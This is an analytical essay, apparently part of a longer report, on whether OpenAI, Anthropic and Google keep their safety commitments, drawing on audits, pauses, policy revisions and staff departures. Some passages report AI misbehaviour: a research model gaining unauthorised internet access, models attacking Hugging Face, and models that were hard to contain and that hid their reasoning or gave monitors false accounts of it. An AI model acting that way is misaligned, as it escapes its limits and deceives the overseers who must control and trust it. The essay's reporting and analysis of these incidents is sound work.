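*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether companies had documented keeping eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the promises into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own public documents, available by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

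The 16 companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple lowest at 13%. The average was only 17% for protecting model weights, the files someone would need to copy a model, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores measure what companies disclosed about meeting their commitments, so they may understate what the companies did. A company has good reason not to publish details of its security, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero also largely did not develop models.

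In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they gave supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Have companies shown that they kept their promises? | How much do the frameworks commit companies to do? |
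| Companies | 16 | 12 |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Typical score | 53% (average) | 18% (median) |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company that combined the best practices found across the 12 would score 54% overall, so the low scores are not simply due to an impossible standard. But the benchmark came from earlier work by some of the same researchers, and a company can score well for a detailed framework that it ignores. Anthropic's overall score of 34% also predates the February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

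The second audit is more useful for judging whether a mission can survive. A company can score 100% for keeping its promises if the promises are vague enough, and several of the labs' revisions made their promises easier to keep.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's new controls increase the computing needed for development by about 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

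OpenAI gave up that time and computing power while competitors kept working. But its models had already caused security incidents, and a company with no safety mission might also stop a system that could expose it to lawsuits or theft. OpenAI also had a reason to pause under its own framework, whose 2025 version called for halting development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI will accept some losses after a visible failure, which is easier than stopping because of a predicted one.

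In response to the August pause, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Axios noted that both companies were slowing some releases but that neither was stopping.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It did not offer the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to selected technology companies, banks and other organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools, and promised them up to $100 million in free use.

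The restriction cost Anthropic the revenue from a general release, though nobody outside the company can say how much. It also helped the company commercially, because large models are expensive to run and Anthropic was short of computing power. The announcement drew attention to the model's abilities and introduced it to some of the world's largest customers. If criminals had used the model for a major attack, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and new regulation. Safety was probably a real reason for the decision, but it was not the only one.

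Later restrictions are weaker evidence because the government was involved, so outsiders cannot tell what the labs would have done voluntarily. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic limited access to their newest models after the Trump administration reviewed them for cybersecurity risks, according to Iran Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

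Anthropic had a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. It kept refusing when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, three days after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause.

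President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic sued, saying the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Anthropic still listed the Pentagon among the risks in its October prospectus, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

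This is the clearest sacrifice of the three, because Anthropic refused even though it knew the likely penalty and could have avoided it by agreeing. It may also have expected some benefit. Many of its staff and customers admired the decision, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. Amodei also argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which is partly a judgment about the product. Still, making an app more popular was a poor reason to risk billions of dollars of business and a fight with the government.

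However, the dispute did not test Anthropic's safety framework. The two limits concerned how a customer could use Claude, and Anthropic could enforce them without slowing its work on stronger models. Stopping its own research would threaten its position against every rival.

### Telling learning from drift

A lab should revise a rule that turns out to be wrong, so a revision does not prove that the lab's mission has weakened. Three questions help in judging a revision. Did the lab change the rule before or after the rule would have applied? Did the change raise or lower the lab's costs? Did an informed outsider agree with the change? The table applies the first two questions to the main revisions.

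| Change | When the lab made it | Effect on the lab's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lengthens a testing interval (October 2024) | After missing the deadline by three days | Lower |
| Google removes its weapons pledge (February 2025) | As rivals were taking on military work | Lower |
| OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards to rivals' (April 2025) | Before using the provision | Lower, if it ever uses it |
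| Anthropic narrows its security standard (May 2025) | Eight days before it applied | Lower |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February 2026) | Less than nine months before meeting its AI research threshold | Lower for pausing, higher for reporting |
| Anthropic gives trustees a say over reviewers (April 2026) | Before its policy required an outside review | Slightly higher |
| OpenAI adds monitoring and safety cases (autumn 2026) | After several incidents | Higher |

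OpenAI's new controls look most like learning, because the company had seen a failure and gave something up to prevent another. Anthropic's security change in May 2025 looks more like drift, because the company lowered the standard just before it was due to apply, though the change may have been technically sensible.

Anthropic's February 2026 rule change was, on balance, drift from its original commitment, even if its argument about competitors is correct. Anthropic made the change early and explained its reasons at length, as a company that was learning would do. But the timing alone is inconclusive, because Anthropic also wrote that it was acting before it reached the higher levels, where it expected the old requirements to become very hard to meet. It removed the promise that could have been most burdensome, and many informed outsiders objected.

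The question about outsiders is the hardest for any lab to answer well, because none of these changes needed an outsider's consent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the lab will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. A lab could make that harder by publishing proposed changes 60 days in advance and refusing to weaken a rule while one of its models is close to the relevant threshold. If the rule is plainly mistaken and the lab cannot wait, an outside reviewer with full access to the evidence could approve an exception and publish the reasons.

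## Staff who join, object, leave or found rivals

Employees often know that a lab is about to weaken a safety rule before outsiders do. They can argue against the change, resign over it or keep quiet. Their choice depends on who they are, what they would lose by leaving and whether anyone listens.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation, and voice means trying to change it by complaining or persuading. Loyalty is an attachment that keeps dissatisfied people from leaving immediately, which gives voice time to work.

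Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them for freight, and Hirschman concluded that the competition had made things worse. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railway no longer heard their complaints, and government money covered the lost revenue. A lab can lose its critics in the same way. If the ten researchers most worried about a new model resign, fewer people will object at the next safety meeting, and the lab can easily afford ten replacements.

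A researcher who quits because AI might cause a catastrophe is still exposed to that risk, unlike a customer who gets away from a bad toaster by switching brands. That is a good reason to stay and argue, but Hirschman warned that it can also become an excuse for staying. American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War kept their posts in the hope of preventing something worse, and their colleagues learned to expect their objections and ignore them.

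### How hiring changes a lab's character

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that an organisation's character comes from the people who join, stay and leave. People apply to places that seem to suit them (attraction), employers hire applicants who seem to fit (selection), and people who find they don't fit tend to leave (attrition). The staff therefore become more alike over time. Founders start the process by hiring the first employees to pursue the founders' goals.

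In 1998, Schneider and colleagues found some support for this in personality tests from about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations. Managers at the same organisation resembled one another more than chance would explain. But the tests measured personality rather than belief in a purpose, and people may also grow alike by working together.

The same process that preserves a mission can also replace it. Once a lab becomes known for high pay, it attracts people who want high pay, and the early employees who believed in the mission may no longer fit in.

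Suppose a lab has 200 employees, 80% of whom joined for its mission. It grows to 4,000, and only 30% of the 3,800 recruits join for the mission. The table shows the result with and without departures.

| Situation | Staff | Joined for the mission | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| After growth, nobody leaves | 4,000 | 1,300 | 32.5% |
| After growth, half the original believers leave and the lab does not replace them | 3,920 | 1,220 | 31.1% |
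| After growth, half leave and the lab replaces them with similar recruits | 4,000 | 1,244 | 31.1% |

Growth causes almost all of the fall in believers' share of staff. Losing 80 of the original believers lowers that share by only 1.4 percentage points. With no departures, believers would have stayed in the majority only if more than 48% of recruits had joined for the mission.

Departures matter much more among senior staff, who decide whether to release a model. If original believers hold 16 of the lab's 20 top posts and half of those believers leave, the eight replacements from the same pool would probably include two or three believers. The believers' share of top posts would then fall from 80% to just over 50%.

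The lab now has about eight times as many believers in the safety mission as it started with, enough to run a large safety department, but they can no longer speak for the staff as a whole.

Anthropic had 5,300 employees when it went public, and it tries to hire people who believe in its mission. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Two former employees said this question was new, and a source said Amodei doubted whether recent recruits were joining for the right reasons.

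Such an interview helps only if insincere applicants are more likely to fail it. For example, if 30% of applicants care about the mission, and 90% of them pass compared with 50% of the others, about 44% of those who pass would be sincere. If the others learned the right answers and also passed 90% of the time, the share would fall back to 30%. Some candidates already pay thousands of dollars for coaching, according to Bloomberg reporting that Mills cites.

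Schneider also warned that successful selection has a drawback, because people who think alike may fail to notice that they are wrong. Staff who joined Anthropic because they believed a careful lab must stay at the frontier are unlikely to be the first to question that belief.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to align AI much smarter than people, meaning how to get it to pursue the aims people intend. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023.

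OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had in July 2023, so the team's share would shrink as OpenAI's total grew. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 a few years later, the team's 20 units would be only 2% of the total. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to receiving the promised amount.

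Sutskever and Leike both resigned on 14 May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that week, moving its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power for crucial research. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

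More people left that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, told Fortune in August that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His figures were estimates, and OpenAI could hire replacements. But some of those who left had spent years arguing with its managers, and new recruits would lack that experience.

### What it cost to criticise OpenAI

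Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign exit agreements promising never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity.

A researcher with $2 million of vested equity could resign over safety and keep the money if she said nothing, but explaining her reasons in public could cost her all of it. In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI made exit easy but made it financially risky to use voice afterwards. The public and OpenAI's own board were therefore likely to miss the explanation, which is the most useful part of a resignation.

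Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. Few employees could have afforded to do the same.

After the Vox report, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI told current and former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they signed the exit papers. It removed the non-criticism clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Because equity is worth little to someone who cannot sell it, OpenAI later said that former employees could sell shares on the same terms as current ones.

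Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had banned criticism of the company, and said Anthropic would not enforce those bans against anyone who raised safety concerns.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calling on labs to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. California has since written part of this into law. From January 2026, large developers there must give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious risks, and may not punish certain safety staff for going to the authorities. These rules do not require managers to act on a warning.

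### Labs founded by people who left

People who leave can also pursue the mission elsewhere. Dario Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic did so after leaving OpenAI, partly because Amodei thought OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had made it too commercial, according to Landymore (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*.

Amodei seems to have had some success raising objections before he left OpenAI. According to a report by The Information, which survives in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), his safety team feared, before OpenAI had started training GPT-3, that the model might reach the level of AGI. Their worries delayed Microsoft's first $1 billion investment by several months. The fear proved wrong, but the episode suggests that OpenAI lost people who could slow a major deal from inside.

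Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company said it would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had sold anything. Its co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta that summer. In November 2025 Sutskever said the company might release AI gradually after all, because people needed to see powerful systems to understand them. The change may be sound, but it would also bring the company closer to the commercial pressure it was founded to avoid.

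Religious movements have split for similar reasons. In 1517 Pope Leo X divided the Franciscans into the Conventuals, who accepted relaxed rules on property, and the stricter Observants. Within about a decade, some friars thought the Observants had grown too comfortable and broke away to form the Capuchins. In *The Social Sources of Denominationalism* (1929), the theologian H. Richard Niebuhr described this pattern, in which a strict sect leaves a comfortable church, prospers, becomes comfortable itself and produces its own dissenters, often within a generation.

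Anthropic may have gone through much of this cycle in less than six years. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in search of more caution, then quit the industry in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). Niebuhr would predict this path, though one researcher's case does not establish a trend.

The comparison with religion fails on one important point. The Capuchins' strictness did not harm the friars they left, and both groups could follow their own rules in peace. But a new AI lab competes with its founders' former employer, and any lab's mistakes can affect people outside the labs.

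Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic followed with Claude in March 2023. Anthropic is now one of the strongest competitors in what Altman, quoted by NPR, called a "race dynamic in the fog of war".

Anthropic may also have improved its rivals' behaviour. It was the first of the three labs to publish a safety framework, and the others followed within about eight months. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) describes how Amodei also uses recruitment to influence competitors. When someone joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to explain this to the companies they rejected.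 Unlike Hirschman's railway customers, who left in silence, these recruits give their reasons. Amodei says that after about five such messages, a rival often sets up a team to do the same thing, but his account is the only evidence that the practice works.

On balance, a split does more to preserve a safety mission than to protect the public. The staff who leave get a company that shares their aims, but the lab they left has fewer people to argue for caution and a new rival to keep up with. A split is most likely to do good if the new lab can do its work without racing other labs, and Anthropic decided early on that it could not.

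### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised the teams that carried parts of its mission.

| Team | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Dissolved in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Dissolved in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left |
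| Mission Alignment | Explaining the mission to staff and the public | Dissolved in February 2026, less than 18 months after it began |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks | Reportedly dissolved in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

The last case is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed the Preparedness team a few weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and had divided the work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the team still existed, and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. Both sides agree that specialists in different areas now handle the work, so they disagree mainly about whether those specialists still count as one team.

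Jain had taken over in July, at first temporarily, when Johannes Heidecke left as head of safety systems. OpenAI also placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety staff under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

A good argument for combining them is that safety researchers can do more if they help decide how to train a model than if they only test it afterwards. But when a training run and a safety test need the same chips, one executive can now settle the conflict, and the chief executive and board may never hear about it. The reorganisations don't prove that OpenAI does less safety work, but frequent changes make it harder for staff to build the standing they need to stop something.

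### Public resignations in 2026

Several people who left Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026 publicly explained why. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its agreement with the Defense Department. She said surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation.

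Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew far more attention. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Neither company immediately answered the reporters' questions.

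*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon considered the labs' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not accuse them of faking it. He argued that researchers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was doing what it could but still lacked "a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

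The day after Coxon quit, Paul Christiano explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) why he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He did not think OpenAI or the industry was on track to make this risk acceptable, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it considerably.

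Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano all saw a grave danger but responded differently. Coxon reached the largest audience but gave up any say inside a lab. Hubinger kept his position and spoke unusually frankly, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates open disagreement. Outsiders cannot tell whether his warning changed any decision. Christiano joined a committee at OpenAI that is the only oversight body at the three labs able to halt a release directly. His choice could do the most good if the committee uses that power, but if it never does, his reputation will have made OpenAI look safer than it is.

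### What staff told Axios and what outsiders signed

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been hard to contain in tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

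OpenAI replied it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It added it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

The sources are numerous for a news report but few compared with the thousands of people at the two companies, and anonymous critics may not be representative. The labs could measure how common these fears are by polling their technical staff anonymously before each major release and giving the results to Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee. If 60% of the people who had tested a model opposed its release, the overseers would have a strong reason to ask why, even if they could not judge the tests themselves.

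Outsiders had made a broader accusation a few days earlier. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. It concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. It had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

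Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and people who want AI developed as fast as possible. This mixture makes the statement hard to dismiss as the view of one faction. But it also means that the signatories would disagree about what Anthropic should do instead, and some of them run their own AI companies. The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is unfair to the February change, which the company announced and defended publicly.

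Amodei defended Anthropic's record in an essay on 30 November. According to Fore, he wrote that the company had given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The critics mainly object that Anthropic alone decides whether that condition applies, and the essay does not change that.

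The statement could still affect Anthropic through hiring. If cautious researchers start to see the company as just another competitor, fewer of them will apply, and its staff will change in the way Schneider described.

### When staff protect a mission

Staff won their clearest victory at Google in 2018. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, a military drone contract, and about a dozen people resigned. Google let the contract expire, and the protest led to its AI Principles, which included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, with no comparable result. Google removed the weapons pledge the following year.

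The protesters in 2018 had the advantages of large numbers, one specific demand and a contract that was small for Google. By 2024 military work was worth more, and competitors were willing to do it. Staff are therefore most likely to protect a mission when the company would lose little money by meeting their demand, which is also when the mission needs the least protection.

Owning shares makes it harder for employees to demand things that would cost the company money. At the offer price, the average Anthropic employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, so a delay that lowered the share price by 10% would cost that employee more than $4 million. Tallarita told NPR that in a dispute over postponing a model, employees could side with the founders against the trustees, and their Class E votes might then matter.

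But wealth can also make people independent. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, which would have given the average employee about $4 million. Someone with that much money can resign on principle more easily than Kokotajlo could. Anthropic's staff are therefore freer to leave than most employees, though their shares also give them an unusually large financial reason to hope that nothing slows the company down.

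Loyalty to a founder is harder to judge. One Anthropic investor said Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive, according to 凤凰网, and employees call his twice-monthly talks to the whole company his "vision quest". Such devotion helps the mission while the leader keeps to it, because staff will accept losses he asks of them. It becomes dangerous if he changes course, since the people best placed to object may trust his judgment more than their own. OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive against the board in November 2023 without seeing the evidence against him. Anthropic's employees have never had to choose publicly between Amodei and the trustees.
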